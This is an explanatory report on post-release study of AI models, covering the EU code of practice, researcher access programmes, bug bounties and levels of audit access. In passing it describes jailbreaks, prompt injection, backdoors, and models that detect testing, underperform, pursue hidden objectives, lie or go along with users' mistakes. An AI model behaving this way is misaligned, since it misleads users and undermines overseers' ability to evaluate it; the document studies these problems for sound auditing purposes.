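# How outside researchers and AI developers study AI models after release

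## What does it mean to study an AI model after release, and who takes part?

Developers test an AI model before they release it, and study of the model continues once the public can use it. University researchers, civil society groups, public authorities, specialised testing organisations and the developers themselves take part. They look at what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what happens to the people who use it.

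The developer, or "provider" in EU law, is the company that builds a model and puts it on the market. A model is released when people outside the developer can use it. They may do so through an app such as a chatbot, through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send the model requests, or by downloading its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers.

### Capability, propensity, affordance, effect

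Suppose a woman who sleeps badly asks a chatbot for advice every night. The model's capability is what it is able to do, such as whether it can explain correctly which sleeping pills clash with her other medicines. Its propensity is what it tends to do, such as whether it warns her about the clash unasked or goes along with her own mistaken diagnosis. Its affordances are what the setting lets it do. The app may give it a memory of earlier nights, a web search or a link to an online pharmacy, and the same advice carries a different risk in each case. The effect is what follows in her life. She may sleep better, or she may put off seeing a doctor for four months.

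A researcher can test a model for a capability in an afternoon with a set of questions and an answer key, but measuring that capability's effect takes months and requires people and a comparison group.

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to gather information about these four things after release. The code is based on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and heavier duties on developers whose models carry "systemic risk". A systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could spread at scale. It also has a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or its foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises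 these developers.

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

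That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives eleven examples of how a signatory might monitor a model on the market. One is supporting scientific study of the model "in collaboration with academia, civil society, regulators, and/or independent researchers". Signatories agree to take the examples into account but don't commit to doing all of them.

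### One name, many versions

The code calls all this post-market monitoring. Its glossary, reproduced in the unofficial full text *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), defines the period as running from the day the developer places a model on the market until the day it retires the model. The glossary also allows for many versions of one model. Developers may train versions further for different purposes, connect them to different tools or fit them with different safeguards.

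Anyone who wants to repeat an experiment needs to know which version of a model was used, and a product name is not enough to identify it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine developers disclose about the models they serve through their APIs. DeepSeek kept using the identifier "deepseek-chat" while it replaced the underlying system across ten documented releases in nineteen months. Seven of the nine developers also ran a chatbot comparable to their API, and none of the seven disclosed which dated version the chatbot used. The same model can also be served differently by different providers. Microsoft's Azure service by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not. Retirement dates can differ too. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until 10 September.

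None of the nine developers in the study published a way for an outsider to check that the model answering through the API is the one described in the safety report. The obstacle does not seem purely technical, since the hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a code computed from its content, so a tester can later confirm that nothing has changed. A single rater did the scoring, though a co-author then audited the evidence. The study measured disclosure, so it does not show how often developers change a model without saying so.

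### Why testing before release leaves questions open

Testers work from uses and misuses that somebody has thought of. A general-purpose model meets far more than those, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the result as an "evaluation gap" between test performance and behaviour in real use. Its medical example is telling. Models that did well on benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare their models, still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers in a study of more than 300,000 real interactions. (The number counts interactions, not unsafe answers.)

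Testing before release misses some faults simply because it covers far fewer conversations than real use. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations will miss the fault about 99 times in 100, but a service with 50 million conversations a day will produce about 50 such replies daily. Failures this rare are usually found only after release, by people who can search the conversation records or who receive users' complaints.

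The test setting can also mislead researchers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, points out that a model may answer the same request differently on different occasions, and that some models have detected that they were being tested. If a model can tell a test from a real conversation, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it behaves in real conversations.

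Developers continue to change AI systems after release, and they can do so without changing the model's weights. They can quickly rewrite the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message. They can also adjust the filters that block certain answers, add a tool, or route some requests to a different version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes regular outside audits of developers, warns that an assessment that was accurate when it was made may mislead within days or weeks.

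*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that harms such as emotional dependency on a chatbot or the slow loss of a skill build up over months of use, so a fixed set of questions put to the model before release cannot reveal them. The paper does not measure this, but its reasoning is hard to fault where the harm lies in the person's habits rather than in any single reply. For example, each night's advice to a poor sleeper could pass review on its own even if the person was coming to depend on the chatbot.

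Practitioners seem to see a lack of work on human factors, meaning how people and systems interact. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and the reverse was true for security. Rao and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected human factors.

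Testing before release is still useful. Brundage and colleagues recount that the British and American government institutes for AI testing have found safety problems in unreleased models, which developers then fixed before launch, when they could not yet harm customers. By the time study after release produces good evidence, the harm may have happened and the model may have changed.

### Who takes part, and what they want

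Several parties hold the information needed to study an AI model after release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes data on how customers integrate and use a model, data on use within particular applications, and data on impacts and incidents. A developer sees the traffic through its own app and API. A hospital or software firm that builds on the model has the records of its own application. A family doctor, the police or a complaints office may know of actual harm that neither the developer nor the hospital or firm knows about. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes a similar division of work for medicine, in which developers track whether the product's behaviour drifts and the organisations that adopt it check the safety of users or of clinical work. It also warns that storing the data separately may prevent anyone from getting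 a complete view.

**Developers** have the most information and access. They have usage records, the weights, versions with few safeguards, and the written reasoning that some models produce before an answer, which users often never see. They also know what they changed recently. Outside study can find a fault before it causes an expensive incident, and a good independent result helps win over cautious customers such as governments. But it can also expose trade secrets, details that would help an attacker, and users' private conversations, which developers may have no legal right to pass on. Developers also judge their own products while under pressure to sell them, which is the main reason outsiders do not want to rely on their word alone.

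**Academics** bring methods, a habit of publishing, and knowledge of medicine, education or psychology that a developer may lack. They want results that others can repeat, so they need stable versions and enough data. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) said that researchers without ties to the leading laboratories were held back by fear of breaching the terms of service, losing their accounts and spoiling their chances of a job at the companies they tested. About 350 researchers had signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise that good-faith research within set conditions will not be punished. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how open developers are, has since added seven indicators on monitoring after release, and having a safe harbour counts towards a developer's score.

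**Civil society groups**, such as consumer organisations, patients' associations and digital rights groups, are often closest to the people a model affects. They can bring complaints and testimony that are missing from benchmarks, and they usually want problems fixed as well as identified. Few have the staff to run large technical tests. A group that joins a developer's study also risks improving the developer's reputation without gaining any say over the product. The code includes a role for these groups, and its recitals mention both expert and lay representatives of civil society as people who can help in understanding a model's effects.

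**Public authorities** want to know whether a developer obeys the law and whether the public is at risk. Their distinctive advantage is legal power, where they have it. They have fewer skilled staff, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues argue against leaving the whole task to governments. Authorities must also protect commercial secrets, and they will be held accountable for harms they overlook.

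**Independent external evaluators** are people or organizations that test models from outside the developer. The code's glossary requires them to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and to be free of its control when they reach conclusions. They want deep access and the right to publish, but the developer usually grants the access and may not invite them back after an unwelcome report. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work at evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would gain from wider auditing. That interest is relevant to the paper's call for more auditing, but it does not make the description of evaluators' position wrong.

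### Three relations between researcher and developer

Researchers can study a model **without the developer's cooperation**. They can open an ordinary account, pay for the API, download the weights if they are public, or recruit users and ask them to share their conversations. Most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. The developer has no say in what the researchers ask or publish, but it can close their account. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample had terms that either forbid benchmarking or could discourage it. Researchers also have no access to the developer's usage records and often cannot tell which version of the model answered.

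In a study **with the developer's cooperation**, the company provides something the public does not get, such as records, staff time or a version of the model without safeguards. This lets researchers study questions that they could not with an ordinary account. But the developer can also substantially influence the study's timing, its scope and what is published. Individually negotiated contracts govern most of this work, and outsiders rarely see the terms. Signatories of the EU code have promised some of this cooperation in advance, including free access for an adequate number of independent external evaluators unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed.

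A public authority can sometimes compel a developer to take part, while a university or charity has no comparable power of its own. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model and order a recall. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can use these powers. For models already on the market when the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027.

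A tester's relation to a developer depends on the basis for access, not on who does the testing. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, but it tests models by agreement with their developers. The EU code is partly voluntary. No company has to sign it, but if a signatory uses it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, the AI Office checks whether the company keeps its commitments.

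## How do outside researchers get to work on a released model?

Most outside researchers start as ordinary customers. Other routes can offer them cheaper access, fewer restrictions on the model, payment or access to the model's internals, but most give the developer some say over the research in return. How much depends on who chooses the question, who pays, who selects the researchers, who can stop the work and who decides on publication.

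### Ordinary accounts

Researchers who use a model as customers need little more than a credit card. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), they can open an account and use its Claude models immediately, without contacting the company. They must live in a country where the service is available. OpenAI reserves some API features for organisations that have verified their identity with a government ID.

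*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many serious faults that outsiders found after models were released. Some safeguards failed in languages for which little training text exists. Customers could also remove safeguards, undetected, through a developer's own fine-tuning service, which trains a model further on examples the customer supplies.

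A researcher with an ordinary account sees only what goes into the product and what comes out. Longpre and colleagues point out that if a chatbot refuses a question, an outsider can hardly tell whether a filter caught the question, the model declined or the app cut the answer short. Each cause would need a different fix.

Repeating a study is even harder once the developer has retired the model. Anthropic provides access to certain retired models in special cases, on request and at the standard price.

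### Open weights and shared machines

A researcher who has downloaded a model's weights can keep working with them without asking anyone's permission. Because she has the file, the model cannot change during her study, and a colleague can repeat the experiment on an identical copy. She can also examine the model's internal activity, train it further or remove its safeguards. The licence may restrict some uses, but the developer cannot switch off her copy.

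The largest open models need several specialised processors at once, which many university groups cannot afford. Public infrastructure fills part of this gap. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, through which researchers apply for computing time, data and models that federal agencies and companies contribute. The foundation also funds the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service led by Northeastern University that keeps large open-weight models running on shared machines. Researchers send the service a short program that reads or changes a model's internal activity while it answers, and receive the results.

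The operators of these services, not the model's developer, decide who can use them. But neither service can give researchers access to the internals of a closed model, and the most widely used models are closed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their leading models. Longpre and colleagues write that researchers would rather test systems with millions of users, where a fault matters immediately, but that rigorous work requires deep access, which the owners of such systems rarely give.

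A downloaded model also lacks most of the product around it. For example, a researcher can test whether an open model goes along with the mistaken diagnosis of the poor sleeper who asks for advice every night, and perhaps work out why. But the researcher can't use it to find out what a commercial app's filters would have done with the same conversation, how the app's memory of earlier nights would have changed the answer, or how many people ask such questions. The result is a good hypothesis about the closed product, which the researcher can then test through an ordinary account.

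### Research credits

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each give selected researchers free use of their APIs.

OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits for work on responsible deployment, the risks of AI and its effects on society. The credits last 12 months and cover any of its publicly available models. Applicants must be actively affiliated with a university or other research organisation, or belong to a nonprofit that does research, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. The company checks that the applicant is genuine and that the proposal fits its research priorities. It reviews applications four times a year and then takes roughly four to six weeks to issue the credits, so a researcher who just misses a review may wait more than four months.

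Anthropic also gives $1,000, and more in rare cases, but only for work it considers high priority in AI safety and alignment (getting models to pursue the aims people intend). The programme does not cover unreleased models or fine-tuning. Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month, may reject them for any reason, and does not reply to unsuccessful applicants.

Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* offers credits and higher rate limits only to people affiliated with an academic institution or academic research organisation. Higher rate limits let them send more requests in a given time. Google states no amount, reviews applications monthly and grants or removes access at its own discretion. Its list of favoured topics starts with evaluations and benchmarks, including those for safety. The page once advertised fine-tuning and "logprobs", the probabilities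 a model assigns to possible next words. Neither appears in a copy that Tech Dev Notes (2026) saved in June, though Google may have edited the page without withdrawing the features.

These programmes mainly subsidise research rather than give researchers extra access. Apart from Google's higher rate limits, the credits buy what any paying customer can buy. How much research they cover depends on the experiment. If a short answer costs one cent, $1,000 pays for 100,000 answers, which is plenty for a questionnaire. If the model has to work through a long task with tools at $5 a run, the same sum pays for 200 runs, which a study comparing several tasks and settings would soon use up.

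OpenAI still holds credit recipients to its usage policies, and it tells those who think they were wrongly suspended to appeal through its help centre. Anthropic enforces its usage policy even against participants who are red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking the model to find its weaknesses.

The companies publish little about how many researchers take part. Anthropic reports that it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a single week, but none of the three companies states on its programme page how many awards it has made.

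Researchers who use a model as a tool can get much more support than those who study the model itself. In August 2026 Anthropic offered scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, fifty times its normal award for safety research, as well as 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. A month earlier OpenAI had announced free access for 100,000 academics through 2027, each of whom may invite four collaborators, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). The 100,000 figure is a target, and the first round has room for 10,000 people at a limited number of universities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). Scientists' heavier computing needs may justify part of the difference in funding. But a psychologist's study of how a chatbot affects its users falls outside Anthropic's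 safety priorities unless the company decides otherwise, and the science programmes are meant for research that uses models as tools.

### Verified users

Developers make their models refuse many questions about hacking and dangerous biology. These refusals also hinder security specialists who are testing their employers' networks. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore relax some restrictions for users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

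The 6 October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels. Individual researchers can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. They show a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and should hear back in about two days. The second level is only for organisations that test systems by breaking into them with the owner's permission, and applicants must attest to background checks and other controls. The top level covers work on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews every application for it with the US government.

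OpenAI had similar levels of access in mid-2026, when it offered GPT-5.5. Under its *Trusted Access for Cyber*, verified defenders got fewer unnecessary refusals, and a smaller group could use a special cyber version of the model. Buying a commercial contract did not guarantee access to that version.

Access for biology research is more restricted. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI admits only vetted organisations, which may use the access only for the activities in their approved application. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its discretion. An organisation that breaks the terms must also cover what OpenAI owes third parties as a result, a clause that university lawyers are likely to examine closely. Anthropic blocks professional biology questions on its Claude Fable models and limits biologists to its Opus models while it builds an access programme for life scientists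 with the US government. It had enrolled the first participants by August.

These programmes serve people who use a model for security or biology work rather than people who study the model itself. An approved researcher may still learn more about the model's abilities, because filters block fewer of her questions. Some safeguards remain after approval, so her results show what a vetted customer can obtain and may still understate what the model could do. She also gives up some privacy, because Anthropic requires most participants to accept data retention so that it can watch for misuse. The company could therefore see the prompts used to study its own model before anyone else sees the findings.

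### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a fault. Developers borrowed the practice from software security and now apply it to jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model give answers it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of questions, which makes it more useful to an attacker.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Anthropic selects the participants, gives them a set of harmful biology questions and lets them attack, for free, a model with the same filters as its latest public one. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that they took part, but they need Anthropic's consent to publish a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may use and publish whatever they submit indefinitely.

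OpenAI runs both public and private bounties. In March 2026 it opened a public one for safety faults, mainly in agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf (OpenAI, 2026). One example is prompt injection, where an attacker plants text that makes someone's agent leak their data. The attack must work at least half the time to qualify. The public bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI handles some of them in private campaigns. In July it doubled the top reward in its private biology bounty to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI selects participants from those who apply and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement.

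Bounties give skilled attackers a legitimate reason to try to break a model's safeguards, and the payouts are large enough that some will try hard. But bounties pay for successful attacks, which is a major limitation for research. Someone who spends three weeks failing to break a filter has produced useful evidence that the filter is strong, but she may earn nothing for it, and the confidentiality terms may keep her from publishing it.

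### Commissioned evaluations, grants and joint papers

A developer can also commission outside evaluators to test a model, on terms the two sides negotiate. Longpre and colleagues warn of a conflict of interest when a company picks its own evaluators, because the evaluators may hope to be invited back.

Some of these arrangements cover unreleased models. Anthropic shares unreleased models only through what it calls "a very limited number" of testing partnerships. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to unreleased models, including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) restricted participants to safety research and let the company review their prompts and withdraw access. Government testing institutes negotiate their own agreements, and in embedded assessments, evaluators work within the developer's organization.

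Grants usually leave researchers more freedom, because the funder pays for a proposal rather than a particular test. Foundations, public agencies and developers all give them. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI made $50 million worth of AI resources available to a group of universities as part of a $250 million initiative. The initiative supports scientific projects in general, so it is unclear how much, if any, pays for critical study of OpenAI's own models.

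Outside researchers work most closely with a developer's staff on joint papers, and this can change what they are allowed to do. Anthropic doesn't exempt researchers who receive its credits from its usage policy, even if they want to attack the model's safeguards for a paper. But it will consider an exemption for a researcher who already works closely with an employee, if that employee starts an internal approval process.

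### Who decides what

The table gives the usual arrangement for each route. Individual contracts can differ, above all for commissioned and joint work.

| Route | Who chooses the question | Who pays | Who selects the researchers | Who may stop the work | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary app or API | Researcher | Researcher | Nobody, beyond sign-up rules | Developer, by closing the account | Researcher, within the terms of service |
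| Downloaded open weights | Researcher | Researcher | Nobody | Nobody, if the researcher keeps to the licence | Researcher |
| Company credits | Researcher, within the developer's priorities | Developer, up to a limit | Developer | Developer | Researcher, within the developer's policies |
| Verified-user access | Researcher, within approved uses | Researcher | Developer, sometimes with a government | Developer | Researcher, within the programme's terms |
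| Private bug bounty | Developer | Developer, for accepted findings | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Commissioned evaluation | Developer, or both by contract | Usually the developer | Developer | Either side, under the contract | Whoever the contract names |
| Grant | Researcher, within the funder's call | Funder | Funder | Funder, by ending payment | Usually the researcher |
| Joint paper | Both | Usually both | Both | Either side | Both |
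| Shared public infrastructure | Researcher, within an approved proposal | Public funds and contributors | Operator | Operator | Researcher |

The developer has the least control over research on open weights and the most over research in a private bounty, where it makes all five decisions. Paying for the research doesn't always bring control over it. For example, a researcher with an ordinary account pays for everything but still depends on the developer to keep the account open.

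### The dispute over selection

Longpre and colleagues called company access programmes "an inadequate substitute for independent research access". They argued that the programmes represent too little of the research community, have too little money and may favour people who share the company's values. They also reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an application, while researchers without connections might never hear back. They based this on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, not on acceptance rates. Outsiders have no good way to check those rates because the companies don't share their lists of applicants and awards.

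Some of the complaint may be out of date. OpenAI now promises applicants an email after the review and says it especially wants to support researchers with limited money and institutional backing. This weakens the claim that famous laboratories get everything, although the $1,000 limit matters less to them. The rules on affiliation still exclude many independent researchers. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a 2025 policy brief from Stanford HAI, went further and attributed companies' reluctance to a fear of exposing flaws in their products. The same people wrote the 2024 paper, so the brief is not independent evidence, and such motives are hard to prove.

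The stricter verification programmes have brought new complaints. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, one user objected that small laboratories often cannot get enterprise accounts and that many life scientists pay for a personal one. In another thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher wrote that Anthropic had verified him instantly, while OpenAI turned him down and its support staff had no way to escalate the case. These are single anecdotes, but OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. That programme is open to select institutions that have service agreements with the company.

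Developers answer that someone has to keep dangerous users out. OpenAI says the information it demands from biologists helps it tell credible research organisations from people without a legitimate scientific need. This can be hard even when the user is a real scientist. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can be legitimate, but Anthropic could not determine whether it was in this case. It closed the accounts because the research was sensitive and the users had tried to conceal what they were doing.

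Cost is the more mundane reason. Anthropic says it doesn't reply to rejected applicants or grant exemptions because it has to sustain a free programme that receives thousands of applications. Privacy matters when researchers ask for records of other people's conversations, but none of the credit programmes offers these records.

Security is a strong reason to vet researchers before lifting a model's protections against biological or cyber attacks. It does little to justify selecting who gets $1,000 of credits, since anyone the developer turns down can buy access to the same model. Developers ration credits mainly because of the money involved, and they could still publish their criteria and the number of awards. Where vetting is needed, the developer doesn't have to do it. Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers let trusted universities or nonprofits authorise researchers' accounts.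 A university could check a biologist's identity and laboratory at least as well as a software company can, and it would have less to lose if the research embarrassed the developer. It would also have to accept responsibility if it vouched for the wrong person.

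## How much access to the model does a study need?

Researchers can find out whether a chatbot warns a poor sleeper that her pills interact badly just by asking it repeatedly in different ways. They may have to examine the model's internal activity to learn why it sometimes fails to give the warning. To learn what the model could do without its safeguards, they need a version that is never released to the public.

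### From answers to weights

With black-box access, researchers send the model inputs and read its outputs, as any user can. That is enough to measure how often the model misses the clash, whether it does so more often in Polish than in English, and whether it gives way when the user insists. The results describe the product as people use it, with its filters on, but don't show which part of it caused a failure.

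Developers can make black-box access more informative by offering a helpful-only version of the model, which has few or no safety restrictions, through the same interface. If the ordinary model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, researchers can't tell from the refusal whether it is able to. They can find out by testing the helpful-only version, and they can measure how well the safeguards work by comparing the two versions. Results from the helpful-only version don't show what a member of the public could obtain.

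Developers can also show researchers the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this reasoning helps researchers distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that refuses or underperforms. It is useful evidence but not proof, because a model can write down reasons that did not determine its answer.

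Grey-box access adds some internal signals, commonly the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the model must answer "yes" or "no" to whether two medicines are safe together, and it wrongly answers "yes" three times in a thousand. Researchers would need thousands of runs to measure that rate from the outputs alone, but they can read it from the probabilities in a single run. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives needing fewer runs as a reason to share the probabilities with evaluators. A single run is less reliable when the model reasons at length before answering, because each run may reach its answer by a different path.

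White-box access gives researchers everything inside the model, including its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while working on an answer) and its gradients, which show how a small change would alter the output. Researchers can use gradients to search for a harmful input step by step instead of guessing. They can also look for a pattern of activity that appears when the model goes along with a user's mistake, suppress it and check whether the model goes back to warning the user. Or they can fine-tune the model to see whether a little training brings out a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally show.

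To answer some questions, researchers need information about the model rather than deeper access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this "outside-the-box" access, which includes the system prompt, the training data, the code and the results of the developer's own tests. If the system prompt tells the model to keep users happy, that sentence may explain why the model didn't mention the pills, and the developer can delete the sentence.

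Access to training data helps researchers tell whether a model has a general ability or has memorized examples. Bucknall and colleagues cite GPT-4, which could draw a unicorn by writing code for a technical drawing package. This is less impressive given that people had posted many animal drawings in the same code online, and GPT-4 may have been trained on them. Access to earlier test results shows researchers what the developer has already tested and whether it published only its best figures.

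Even with full access to the model and its records, researchers could not tell whether the sleeper puts off seeing her doctor. They would need usage data or access to the users themselves.

Researchers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the researcher's own data as grey-box access. Researchers who report "grey-box access" should therefore list what they could do with the model.

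### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues started the present debate at a time when outside audits of the leading closed models relied mainly on black-box access. Their first objection is that a model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to cover. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and jailbreaks and backdoors escape ordinary test sets. (A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.)

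They also object that auditors can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a good result may come from a filter that an attacker could get past. A developer that knows the test can also train the model to answer those questions well without fixing the underlying fault. A model trained this way could pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reach its decisions in a biased way.

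Companies have an interest in arguing that limited access is enough. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least black-box access, because it produces concrete evidence about the system under audit, works for any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. They also write that its results faithfully show how a system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor tests the version people use and the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere.

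The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Auditors can miss how a product behaves if they never query it, but queries alone may not show why it behaves that way or what other people could make it do. Casper and colleagues ask for deeper access when a high level of scrutiny is wanted, and they ask auditors to always disclose what access they had.

### Three proposed levels

Signatories of the EU code promise external evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues tried to define it. They surveyed published evaluation reports, existing standards and research on open models, consulted experts, and sorted what they found into three access levels, each including everything in the one before it.

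| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Questions and answers, helpful-only versions, versions saved during training, chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks each token, token probabilities, filter responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines, full access to the filters |
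| **Training data** | Sensitive topics included, topics and sources excluded, intended behaviour, areas covered by later training | Nothing further | Detailed contents and how the developer selected them |
| **Product settings** | System prompt, tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools and data, settings used when the model answers | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
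| **Developer's own tests** | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| **Safeguards** | List of safeguards, design and measured performance of filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules on staff access |
| **Time** | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
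| **Suggested for** | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match three standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They acknowledge that the code can be read in other ways. They also relied on public information, so they may have underestimated how much access some companies already give evaluators.

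The access levels are meant for dangerous-capability tests, mostly on models before release, but researchers who study released models can also use them as a checklist. The lowest level, AL1, is labeled "black-box model access and minimal information", yet it includes helpful-only versions of the model, the chain of thought and the option to turn the filters off. Paying customers normally get none of these, so most outside research on closed models is done with less access than AL1.

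As precedents for AL2, developers have let outsiders fine-tune models, see token probabilities and change how a model picks its next token. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given British and American government testers details of their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies today. They know of no closed model on which external evaluators have tried white-box methods, so the case for AL3 depends on results from open models.

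A developer doesn't have to give the same level of access in every row. One that is worried about trade secrets might give deeper access to the model and disclose less about how it was built. One with little time to spare might share token probabilities so that evaluators need fewer runs. But more access of one kind can't always make up for less of another. A backdoor can remain very hard to find with black-box access even if the evaluator has the entire training set, and a large collection of internal reports is of little use to someone who has only a week to read them.

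Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Their scale has four assurance levels, and current practice reaches the first at best. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An audit with deep access to a model could still rank low if the auditors had to take the company's word that it was the right model.

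### Measuring what access is worth

Until recently, the debate over access relied more on principle than on measurement. One exception was an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. But a comparison of two teams can't show how much each kind of access contributed.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tries to measure how much of each resource an audit needs. Cen also co-wrote the 2024 defence of black-box access. The study simulates the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that takes in information from the model under audit and outputs a verdict. It varies the probe's access to the model, the number of queries (data) and the size of the probe (compute). Access ranges from the model's final answer, through its probabilities,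 to its hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output.

The researchers trained and tested a probe for every combination of access depth and number of queries, repeating each 64 times with different random choices. They then drew contour lines through the combinations that scored equally well. If a contour joins "deep access, few queries" to "shallow access, many queries", an auditor can make up for shallower access with more queries, or for fewer queries with deeper access.

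The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For this task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data. Deeper access reduced the error in the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. The small benefit of deeper access makes sense, because the gap can be calculated from the model's outputs alone.

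In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to catch it. The test used 1,500 small classifiers and scored the probe on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating honest from false responses. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind the prediction raised the average by 0.08, the last hidden layer by a further 0.06, and the first hidden layer by another 0.05. That brings the average to only about 0.7, so deep access made detection possible but not reliable.

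The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The lies came from a public collection of conversations, some of which included instructions for the model to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model got a statement wrong with those instructions but right without them. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

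Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035. Full access raised it by 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's, whose lies the probe could already detect fairly well from the text.

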